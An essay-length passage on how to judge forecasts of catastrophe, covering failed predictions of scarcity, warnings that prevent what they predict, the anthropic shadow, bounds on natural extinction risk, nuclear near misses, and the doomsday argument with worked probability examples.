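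One of Landau-Taylor's own examples is hard to classify as a false alarm. In a parliamentary debate of 1932, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through attack from the air. The Second World War brought the bombing of London, Dresden and Tokyo. It killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, by Landau-Taylor's estimate, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier. Baldwin was wrong that European civilisation would be wiped out, but a listener who dismissed his warning because earlier prophets had been wrong would have been badly unprepared for 1940.

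### Malthus, Ehrlich and The Limits to Growth

People who make the induction often cite three predictions of scarcity as if they had failed in the same way. They did not.

Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food can at best increase by a fixed amount in the same time. If both start at 1 and food rises by 1 each period, after 225 years population would be 512 and food 10, so hunger, disease or restraint must hold population down long before then. He was describing a permanent pressure that would keep most people poor, and he set no date for a collapse.

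Malthus's own figures suggest that he wasn't wrong about food. He allowed for a tenfold increase in food by about 2023, and world population has grown only about eightfold since 1800. If farmers had done no better than he allowed, there would still have been more food per person than in his day. His more damaging mistake was to assume that people who have enough to eat will go on multiplying until food runs short. In rich countries with plenty of food, parents had fewer children. This is a reason to reject every later argument that relies on the same assumption, but not a reason to doubt any others.

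Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened with the claim that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any crash programmes. There were terrible famines in that decade, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but nothing on that scale.

A failed prediction should reduce trust in a confident forecaster more than in a cautious one. Suppose that an unreliable forecaster misses 90 per cent of the time, while a reliable one who claims 95 per cent confidence misses 5 per cent of the time. A reader who starts with odds of 9:1 that the forecaster is reliable should multiply them by 0.05/0.90 after one miss, which gives 1:2, or a 33 per cent probability. If the forecaster had claimed only 50 per cent confidence, the multiplier would be 0.50/0.90, and the reader would still be at 5:1, or 83 per cent. Rode says that Ehrlich has described his predictions of environmental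 collapse as having "near certainty". Missing with that much confidence is a good reason to distrust Ehrlich's later forecasts, but a much weaker reason to distrust someone else's.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to dismiss. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an association concerned with global problems, using World3, a computer model that links population, capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. More people have more children, and more industrial capital allows more investment, so population and capital grow exponentially until shortages or pollution slow them. The group ran 12 scenarios covering 1900 to 2100 and insisted that these were not predictions. In "business as usual", resources run down and industry, food and population fall. In a variant with twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead.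 Very rapid technological progress delays the decline until late in the century, and only one scenario, the "stabilised world", avoids it.

Researchers still compare these scenarios with data. Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that business as usual fitted best. In 2021 Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* tested four scenarios and found that the doubled-resources and rapid-technology ones matched the data most closely. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023), adjusted parameters chosen from 35 candidates to bring the model closer to eight series of data covering up to 50 years. Its measure of the gap between model and data was 0.332 for business as usual and 0.347 for the doubled-resources scenario, and the adjustments reduced it to 0.272. In the adjusted model, resource depletion still causes a collapse between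 2024 and 2030.

There are several reasons not to read this as a forecast of collapse by 2030. Nebel and colleagues write that the timing of the peak is unreliable. One of their adjusted parameters is impossible because it puts 102 per cent of the potential labour force at work, and the adjusted model tracks food and human welfare less well than the original. They used fossil fuel consumption to represent resources, which measures how fast people are using the fuels, not how much is left. Landau-Taylor says that food, metals and fossil fuels are far more abundant now than in 1972.

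A more general difficulty is that most of the data come from the years before the predicted peak, when the scenarios still look much alike. All the versions that Nebel and colleagues plotted follow the actual population closely. Of Herrington's two best matches, one leads to a collapse and the other to a long plateau. If a scenario with an early collapse and one without it would both have produced roughly the last 50 years, we can't use those years to tell which we are in. So *The Limits to Growth* has not failed as Ehrlich's forecasts did, but it has not passed the kind of test they faced either.

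### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People sometimes prevent a harm because they were warned about it, so a count of false alarms can include warnings that were right. Suppose 30 of 100 warnings are about harms that would happen if nobody acted, and people prevent 20 of those harms. Only ten warnings come true, and somebody reading the record would conclude that 10 per cent of the warnings were right, although 30 per cent were.

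Ten per cent is a fine forecast if people respond to new warnings as they did to old ones, but it is badly wrong as a guide to whether they should respond, because the chance of harm without action is 30 per cent. If everybody stopped listening because most past warnings had not come true, 30 of the 100 warnings would come true instead of ten.

The thinning of the ozone layer is a strong case. Scientists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, used in fridges and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut them, and industry found substitutes. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) give a UN estimate that this avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. These figures depend on a model, because nobody can observe cancers that didn't happen. But researchers had measured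 the loss of ozone and worked out the chemistry, so we have good evidence that the danger was real, independent of people's decision to act on it.

Someone who defends a failed warning by saying that it prevented the harm has to show that people acted because of it, that what they did was enough to prevent the harm, and that the harm would otherwise have come. Without such evidence, the same defence could be made for any failed prophecy, since a prophet could always say that prayer had prevented the end of the world.

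The swine flu alarm of 1976 meets the first of these conditions and fails the others. After a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them, President Ford ordered vaccines for the whole country. Experts had reasons to worry, including their own induction from the past, since every new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had the vaccine before officials halted the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. No epidemic came. The vaccine didn't prevent one, since the strain did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, as Hansen and Tickner report. They also think the decision was not obviously wrong given what people knew at the time.

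Ehrlich's forecast is harder to defend, because he said that hundreds of millions would starve whatever programmes people began. His defenders might argue that his book frightened governments into supporting new crop varieties and family planning, which prevented the famines. Even if those programmes did save hundreds of millions, his forecast was still false.

The evidence is divided on whether the world acted on the warnings in *The Limits to Growth*. According to Landau-Taylor, most wealthy countries required cleaner industry during the 1970s, and this largely solved the pollution problem, although he doesn't claim that the book was the cause. Nebel and colleagues write that the world largely ignored the book's 1972 warnings. If there is no collapse in 2040, anyone who agrees with them can't explain its absence by saying that the world took the book's advice.

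## What survivors can learn from having survived

Rode remarks that people can observe the outcome of a truly apocalyptic forecast only when it fails, which makes the record of extinction forecasts hard to use. Suppose that each of 1,000 inhabited planets has a prophet who predicts extinction by a certain date. If half the prophets are right, people on the 500 remaining planets look back and find that the forecast failed. If only ten are right, people on the 990 remaining planets find the same. Every extinction forecast that survivors in any era can check has therefore failed, however reliable such forecasts are.

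This is an observation selection effect, a distortion of the evidence that arises because only those who survived or exist can observe it. Similar distortions occur where nobody dies, and *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes one on the forecasting website Metaculus. If an event has no scheduled date, the question about it closes when the event happens, so the closed questions contain too many events that came early. Researchers can easily remove that bias because it comes from how they assemble the data, but nobody can collect the missing reports from extinct planets.

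We may still learn something from having survived. A planet is nearly twice as likely to survive if 10 prophets in 1,000 are right as it is if 500 are. The dispute is over whether its inhabitants may use that fact.

### What 200,000 years rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to limit the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has thought of. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ per year, which makes the chance of surviving for t years

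P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, μt is a little over 14, and the chance of surviving that long is roughly one in a million. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, μt is 2.3 and the chance is 10 per cent. A longer record of survival would put a tighter upper bound on the yearly risk.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk at which survival had a 10% chance | Yearly risk at which it had a one-in-a-million chance |
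|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossils) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

If the yearly risk is 1 in 14,000, the chance of having survived is one in a million. The probability that the risk is that high also depends on how likely it seemed before considering our survival, but the evidence would outweigh almost any initial estimate. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of that risk over a negligible one would end with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it.

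The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over the whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and the same calculation for 81 years of survival gives a very weak bound. At the 10 per cent standard, it excludes only yearly risks above 2.8 per cent. At that level, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 24 years.

Some dangers are partly natural and partly human, such as a new disease that spreads by air travel. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have made the danger at least 14 times greater than it was for our ancestors.

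### Whether lucky survivors would see a long past

Perhaps only a species with a long past can do archaeology. If writing and science take 200,000 years to develop, any species that can date its own fossils will find that it has survived at least that long, even if most species like it die out sooner.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding to their model the point at which humans become able to study their own past. They then asked how probable a 200,000-year record would be among species that reach this point before going extinct. In their simplest version, the ability has the same chance of arising every year. Even if it typically takes billions of years to arise, the one-in-a-million bound rises by a factor of only about 1.2, and the 10 per cent bound by a factor of less than 2.

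The correction is small because, if species tend to die out quickly, the few that survive long enough to develop science will usually have developed it early. Suppose that species typically last 1,000 years and that science takes a million years to arise on average. Hardly any species will last more than a few thousand years, so nearly all of those that develop science will do so within that time. Their scientists will find that their species is young, and would be very surprised to find that it was 200,000 years old.

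This reasoning fails if science cannot arise early. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, every scientist will find a past at least that long, and the record provides no information about the risk under this way of correcting for selection. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible. With one extinction every 10,000 years on average, a species would have about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who accepts that we were so lucky has to explain why science developing early would be even less likely. There is evidence of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development seems to have varied greatly.

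Other species provide a separate check, because we can observe their extinctions. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which gives a single species an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. If the human record were badly misleading and the true annual risk were far above 1 in 14,000, we would expect similar species to have died out much faster than they did.

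### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that survivors who estimate risks from their own past will systematically underestimate them. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption occurs in some period, and Q the probability that humanity survives if it does. There will be people afterwards if no catastrophe occurred (probability 1 − P) or if one occurred and they survived it (probability PQ). The probability that survivors have a catastrophe in their past is therefore

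PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has probability P = 0.5 and a planet's inhabitants survive it with probability Q = 0.1, then of 1,000 planets, 500 escape it and 500 suffer it, but inhabitants survive on only 50 of those 500. So 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, about 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q falls towards zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

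"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of events that we could not find in our past. For example, nobody could discover that a 100-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth within the last million years, because nobody would be here to find the crater. The paper argues that the shadow affects risk estimates based on the Earth's own record, including those for large impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Astronomers can partly avoid the problem by counting asteroids through telescopes.

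Their example of a near-extinction is the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which they say may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt this. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at that time. If humans had survived Toba only by great luck, other species should have suffered too.

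The same worry arises about particle colliders. Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for 4.5 billion years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we would find an intact Earth however often such collisions destroy planets. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because observers on late ones need their part of the universe to stay intact for longer. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they inferred that such events happen less than once per billion years on average.

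### Counting survival as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but argues that it gives survivors no reason to correct their estimates. The formula shows what survivors will probably find if P has a given value, but survivors don't know P, and their survival is evidence about it.

Suppose they consider only two values of P, 0.5 and 0.1, with Q = 0.1 in both cases, and find no catastrophe in their past.

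| Out of 1,000 planets | If P = 0.5 | If P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 900 |
| Catastrophe, with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Catastrophe, no survivors | 450 | 90 |

If survivors take the record at face value, a past without catastrophe favours the lower risk by 900 to 500, or 1.8 to 1. To correct for the shadow, they would look only at planets with survivors. Of those, 98.9 per cent have a quiet past if the risk is low and 90.9 per cent if it is high, so a quiet past favours the lower risk by only 1.09 to 1. But this correction leaves out their survival, which also favours the lower risk, by 910 to 550, or 1.65 to 1. Multiplying 1.65 by 1.09 gives 1.8 again, so survivors who already count their own survival as evidence don't need to correct for the shadow.

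*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with a harmless catastrophe that sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But once they have counted the catastrophes in their record, they learn nothing more about the rate from the colour of the sky.

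Defenders of the shadow can reply that people could have seen a green sky, whereas nobody could have observed their own extinction. They might compare us to someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, who learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas answers that what she can learn depends on how she got the net. If she knows that somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish.

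He also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and is in no danger from eruptions on Earth. Jill could have found that life on Earth had ended, so she can plainly treat its survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about Earth's history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason for that to change anyone's estimate of the eruption rate.

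*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses survival rates to test whether survivors can learn from having survived. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. A reader named Jonas Moss at first argued that this tells you nothing about which gun you have. If so, you should not care whether you keep the gun or swap it for the other before a second round. But people who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who swap survive both about once in 1,000, so a rule that rates the two choices as equally good is hard to defend.

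The post does describe two conditions that would together make the shadow real. There must be so many inhabited planets that somebody was bound to be alive at our stage of history whatever the risk, and our reference class must contain only observers at that stage. What "the same stage" would mean for aliens is unclear. If the class is wider, the doomsday argument replaces the shadow. The shadow also disappears under the self-indication assumption, the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

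Thomas concedes that his analysis depends on a disputed choice about when people should match their degrees of belief to known chances. Philosophers and scientists still disagree about the underlying rules. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose multiplying the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists by the probability that, given this, you are that person rather than some other observer. The first factor treats existence as evidence, as Thomas does. The second falls as the total number of observers rises, which is the reasoning behind the doomsday argument. They also argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough, which gives little support to a class as narrow as the shadow requires.

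Correcting for selection makes little difference to the bound on natural extinction. Thomas thinks that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues should not have made the correction, because they took it as given that humans became observers and ignored that fact as evidence about the risk. If he is right, the original bound of 1 in 14,000 stands. With their simplest correction, it becomes about 1 in 12,000.

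### Russell's three outcomes

In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways. Human life would be extinct, people would have returned to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would rule the world and hold all the major weapons. He was sure that the existing system of independent states could not continue. In 2000 that system was still in place, and several states had nuclear weapons.

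The strict form of the claim is false even if the world avoided extinction and barbarism only by luck. Under that claim, a world that avoided both should have had a world government, and there wasn't one.

A milder version treats the three outcomes as very probable. Suppose that a follower of Russell in 1950 gave a 20 per cent chance to extinction, 20 to barbarism, 40 to world government and 20 to none of these, while an optimist gave them 5, 5, 10 and 80. None of the three happened, which was four times as probable on the optimist's view. If we accept the anthropic shadow and leave out extinction, the follower's figure for this result rises from 20 to 25 per cent and the optimist's from 80 to 84, so the evidence still favours the optimist by about 3.4 to 1. The correction is small because two of Russell's three outcomes would have left survivors who could see that he was right.

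Russell's confidence makes sense only if the yearly risk of nuclear war was high. A 90 per cent chance of war within 50 years requires a risk of about 4.5 per cent a year. Hellman's 2008 estimate for a full-scale war arising from a Cuba-like crisis was between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of fifty years without such a war is 10 per cent at a yearly risk of 4.5 per cent and 78 per cent at Hellman's highest figure, so the absence of war favours Hellman's figure by nearly eight to one. But Hellman had already used the historical record to make his estimate, so we can't treat that record as independent confirmation.

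The same 50 years without nuclear war are much weaker evidence for distinguishing between smaller risks. The chance of getting through them was 61 per cent if the yearly risk was 1 per cent and 95 per cent if it was 0.1 per cent, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. Russell was probably wrong to think that catastrophe was nearly inevitable without a world government. But he may have been right that the danger was serious, since a world with a 1 per cent yearly risk would get through half a century without nuclear war more often than not.

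### Near misses and a war that leaves witnesses

Near misses provide evidence that a count of wars leaves out. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped signalling charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him. In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm.

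John F. Kennedy put the odds of war in the 1962 crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Even the lower figure, averaged over 50 years, comes to about 0.8 per cent a year from that crisis alone, more than Hellman's highest estimate. But Kennedy's odds were a participant's judgement, and nobody can repeat the crisis to check them.

A near miss shows that there was a route to war and that something blocked it. If five incidents had each carried a one in three chance of war, the chance of escaping all five would have been 13 per cent. At one in twenty each, it would have been 77 per cent. Our escape therefore favours the lower estimate of risk by about six to one, although it doesn't show that any particular incident was safe. The list of incidents may also be incomplete, since governments keep near misses secret.

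These figures need little correction for selection effects, even if the critics of the anthropic shadow are wrong. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments where people live, to cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for the sake of a calculation, that 0.1 per cent of nuclear wars would cause extinction. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.999, the formula for the shadow gives 49.97 per cent, so survivors would find a nuclear war in their past almost exactly as often as one occurred. Even if one nuclear war in ten caused extinction, the result would be 47 per cent. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is therefore fair evidence about how often such wars start.

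Years without nuclear war are no evidence about how many nuclear wars would end in extinction. Ćirković and colleagues draw this conclusion from a version of their model with several possible disasters, in which people who have seen none of them learn nothing about how deadly they are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose a 0.1 per cent chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone by darkening and cooling the Earth with smoke from burning cities. Combining this with Kennedy's lower odds of war, they get an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times their cautious bound for all natural causes. The years of peace cannot support the 0.1 per cent figure, so evidence for it would have to come from research on climate and food supplies.

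## The doomsday argument and the objection from earlier people

The doomsday argument starts from a person's birth rank, which is their place in the order of all humans ever born, and draws a conclusion about how many people are still to come. *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, from the Population Reference Bureau, estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, so a baby born that year has roughly that rank. She will be among the very first humans if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, but her rank will be ordinary if humanity dies out within a few centuries. People who accept the argument treat this difference as evidence that humanity will die out fairly soon.

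The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. Bostrom analyses both in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). He thinks the argument fails, but not for the reasons most people give. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) examines a later argument derived from it, about how important our time is.

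### From a birth rank to a forecast

Carter and Leslie's version depends on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of all actual observers in one's reference class. If the class is all humans, past, present and future, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that N humans will ever live. Someone who didn't know her birth rank should give every rank from 1 to N the same probability, 1/N.
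2. Her actual rank, 117 billion, therefore had a probability of 1/N on any total of at least 117 billion, and zero on any smaller total.
3. This probability is higher when N is small. Her rank is therefore evidence for smaller totals over larger ones.
4. A smaller total leaves fewer births to come, and so probably an earlier end.

Take just two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose that the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids gives the smaller total a probability of 1 per cent, or odds of 1:99. Then

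odds after = 1:99 × (1/200 billion) / (1/200 trillion) = 1:99 × 1,000 = 1,000:99

which is a probability of about 91 per cent. The rank of 117 billion has dropped out of the calculation, and any rank up to 200 billion would give the same result. This is convenient, because nobody knows the figure well. Bostrom uses about 60 billion and Brewer and colleagues about 50 billion, and PRB warns that little is known about the size of the population before the year 1, when nearly half of the births took place.

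Leslie stresses that the argument only shifts a probability. Someone who began by giving the smaller total one chance in a million would raise that to about one in a thousand, and could still expect a long future. The smaller total also need not mean an early end. At the present rate of about 135 million births a year, the 83 billion births still to come under that total would take about 600 years. At a tenth of that rate, they would take about 6,000 years.

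Bostrom explains the reasoning with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Mr Simpson picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and finds that it is number 7. He should now be 99.999 per cent sure that he picked the small urn, because number 7 had a one in ten chance of coming out of that urn and only a one in a million chance of coming out of the other.

*The Noonday Argument* (2021) traces the shift to a general feature of Bayesian reasoning rather than to anything special about the end of history. If a hypothesis allows many outcomes, each of them has a low probability under it. A person's birth rank therefore most strongly supports a total equal to that rank, which would make her the last human. This was as true for a Roman as it is for us. Only the prior probabilities of the different totals keep someone who uses the argument from expecting the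 end today.

### Gott's bound

Gott's version uses no prior. He assumes nothing is special about our position, so a person's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere among all the births there will ever be. There is then a 95 per cent chance that she is not among the first 5 per cent of humans, in which case the total is less than 20 times her rank. For a rank of 117 billion, the bound is about 2.3 trillion. At the present birth rate, humanity would reach it in about 16,000 years.

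The prediction requires a known rank, indifference about which rank one would have, given the total, and no other useful information about the total. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) presents only the first two as requirements. Bostrom illustrates the third by imagining somebody who applies Gott's method to Stonehenge while belonging to a gang that plans to blow it up that night. For that person, the age of the stones would be a poor guide to how long they will last.

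The two versions agree if a person gives each total N a prior probability proportional to 1/N, so that a total between 1 and 2 trillion seems as likely as one between 2 and 4 trillion. Multiplying by the likelihood, which is also 1/N, gives a probability proportional to 1/N². One twentieth of that probability lies above 20 times her rank, which is Gott's result. Someone who uses Gott's bound is therefore reasoning as if she held this prior, whether or not the evidence supports it.

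Gott also used his method to predict how long things will last. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old. His method gives a 95 per cent chance that an observer sees a thing during the middle 95 per cent of its lifetime, in which case its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. The Wall should therefore have lasted between about ten weeks and 312 years more. It fell 20 years after his visit. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober reports Gott's result for humanity, which is that a species that has lasted 200,000 years should last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

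If we count births instead, the same rule gives between 3 billion and 4.6 trillion more births, which would take from 22 to about 34,000 years at the present rate. The ranges differ so much because the population has grown. A random moment in human history probably falls in the Stone Age, while a random birth probably falls in the last few thousand years. Bostrom counts births because the self-sampling assumption is about people, but a reader who starts only from the idea that our position is not special has no obvious reason to prefer births to years.

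### The Roman and the Cro-Magnon

A common objection to the doomsday argument is the earlier-date test: people long ago could have argued in the same way and would have been wrong. Von Foerster's defenders can reply that conditions changed after 1960, but this usual defence hardly works here, because a birth rank shifts the odds between two totals by the same factor whatever the conditions are. A Roman had no nuclear weapons to fear, so she could reasonably have started with a lower prior for an early end, but she would have had to multiply her odds by the same number as we do.

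Romans also had no estimates of past births, so we have to use modern ones, which the table takes from PRB. The third column is twice the number of births so far, which is the bound Gott's rule gives at even odds.

| Date | Births so far (billions) | Bound at even odds (billions) | 95% bound (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 BC | 7.9 | 16, passed before AD 1 | 157, not yet reached |
| 8000 BC | 9.0 | 18, passed before AD 1 | 180, not yet reached |
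| AD 1 | 55 | 110, passed between 1950 and 2000 | 1,100, not yet reached |
| AD 1200 | 82 | 163, not yet reached | 1,632, not yet reached |
| 2022 | 117 | 234, not yet reached | 2,340, not yet reached |

The Roman's 95 per cent bound of 1.1 trillion births still holds, and at the present birth rate it will hold for about another 7,000 years. Even the bound of a Cro-Magnon, one of the early modern humans of Ice Age Europe, still holds, although it has only about 300 years left if he lived around 50,000 BC. Both would have lost a bet at even odds, though the Roman would not have lost his until the late twentieth century.

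This apparently good record is no evidence for Gott's rule, because it follows from the rule's arithmetic. The 95 per cent bounds have already failed for people with birth ranks below 5.85 billion, who make up 5 per cent of the 117 billion births so far. The figure would be 5 per cent on any planet at any date, however long its inhabitants went on to last.

The Carter-Leslie version does worse. Suppose that the Roman compared a total of 60 billion births with one of 60 trillion and gave the smaller a prior of 1 per cent. Her birth rank of 55 billion would have multiplied the odds of the smaller total by 1,000, making her 91 per cent sure of it. She would have been wrong, because humanity passed 60 billion births before the year 300.

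But we chose those two totals knowing what would happen. If she had compared 200 billion with 200 trillion, her odds would have shifted just as far, and nothing since would have proved her wrong. If she had instead spread her credence over many totals in the way that matches Gott's rule, she would have given a total below 60 billion only an 8 per cent chance (5/60), and a total of at least 117 billion a 47 per cent chance (55/117). Even somebody who was certain that humanity would reach 117 billion births would have given that outcome only about twice the probability she did. The Roman's case is therefore a strong reason not to do the calculation with two hand-picked totals, but only weak evidence against the doomsday argument as a whole.

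Another objection is that the argument shifts everyone's estimate towards an earlier end, whatever their date or evidence. A forum post, *Suspicious arguments regarding cow counting*, replies that we should expect this if our usual way of handling evidence is biased. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too light needs the same correction every time. But we would still want a reason to think the scale reads light, and the only reason to think our usual way of handling evidence is biased is the self-sampling assumption itself.

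### Six dates on the calendar

*The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns these totals into calendar dates. For six moments in history, it uses Gott's rule to calculate the date by which humanity would have a 50% chance of having ended.

| Viewpoint | Births so far (billions) | Births per year (millions) | Date with a 50% chance of doom |
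|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 BC | 25 | 8.6 | 219 BC |
| AD 180 | 58.3 | 19.2 | AD 3210 |
| AD 1200 | 81.6 | 27 | AD 4220 |
| 1965 | 60 (an older estimate) | 120, growing 2% a year | 2085 |
| 2005 | 114 | 137 | 2835 |
| Today | 118 | 132 | 2919 |

Only the first date has passed, and a Mesopotamian farmer would have had little reason to panic at an even chance of the world lasting another 1,800 years. The post concludes that the argument mostly predicts a long future. Applied today, it gives an 8 per cent chance of doom by 2100.

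The dates depend heavily on assumptions about births, and the post's assumptions are inconsistent. Its figure for 2000 BC is correct only if the population keeps growing, while its figures for AD 180 and 1200 are based on constant births. With constant births, the Mesopotamian's date would be about AD 900, which has also passed. If the population had instead kept growing as it did between AD 1 and 1200, the farmer of AD 180 would have an even chance of doom by about 2270, more than 900 years earlier than the table shows. The frightening date for 1965 comes from extending the growth of the 1960s, the same mistake that made von Foerster's forecast fail. The late dates therefore come largely from assuming that births grow slowly or stay constant, and a birth rank alone supports no particular date.

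The post calls a prediction reasonable if a layman of the time would have accepted it. This tests how surprising the argument would have seemed, not whether it was right. As the post acknowledges, Christians around 1200 often expected the end much sooner than 4220, but their surprise at that date would not be evidence against it.

A commenter on the post says the calculation would be correct for an alien in the Andromeda galaxy who knows only how many humans have lived, how many are alive and how long they live. The alien would expect his estimate to change sharply as soon as he learned anything else. We already know about antibiotics, viruses and nuclear weapons, so if we used his figure, we would be answering the question from his position instead of ours.

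### Whether early people are just unlucky

In the next chapter of his book, "Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument", Bostrom grants that the Cro-Magnon's predictions would have failed. He says that this is no objection, because a good probabilistic method will mislead some people. If everybody guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90 per cent will be right.

In the same chapter he answers Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, who imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 people. Each person in turn predicts that the total will be at most twice their own rank. Of the 1,000 predictions, 501 are right and 499 wrong, which Korb and Oliver call a lousy record. Bostrom replies that the method itself gives the bound they chose only a 50% chance of being right; looser bounds are right more often.

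| Prediction | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total at most 2 times my rank | 501 | 499 |
| Total at most 3 times my rank | 667 | 333 |
| Total at most 20 times my rank | 951 | 49 |
| Total at most 30 times my rank | 967 | 33 |

Brewer and colleagues give a similar defence using countries. They imagine a woman who has grown up in a cell and knows nothing about the size of any country. If she learns that she comes from Monaco, she should think it 75 per cent likely that Monaco has more people than the United States. She is wrong, but she has reasoned correctly from unusual evidence. Any statistical method will mislead somebody who happens to get unusual data. This case is peculiar because the misled people really exist, while the unlucky samples in ordinary statistics are usually hypothetical.

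These points answer the charge that the method is unreliable on average, but they do not settle what someone should believe if she knows her rank and knows that she may be early. Everybody born around the year 1 had nearly the same rank, so they would all have been right or all wrong. The success of people born much later would not have helped them.

An example that Bostrom uses for another purpose shows the difficulty. Suppose that the universe contains a million small civilisations, with 200 billion people each, and a million large ones, with 200 trillion each. If everybody uses Gott's 95 per cent bound, 95 per cent of people in every civilisation are right. But of the two million people with a rank of 117 billion, one in each civilisation, only half are right, because each predicts a total below 2.3 trillion. The rule's 95 per cent average comes almost entirely from people with ranks above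 10 trillion. If these two million people instead used the Carter-Leslie version, starting from even odds and counting only their own species, each would be 99.9 per cent sure of living in a small civilisation, and half would be wrong.

Bostrom agrees that someone who knew these proportions should say 50 per cent. He says the self-sampling assumption gives wrong answers if people leave out "outsiders", his term for observers who belong in the reference class. But we don't know how many long-lived civilisations there are, or whether there are any others. He argues that without this knowledge the doomsday argument still applies, because our early rank is evidence that long-lived species are rare.

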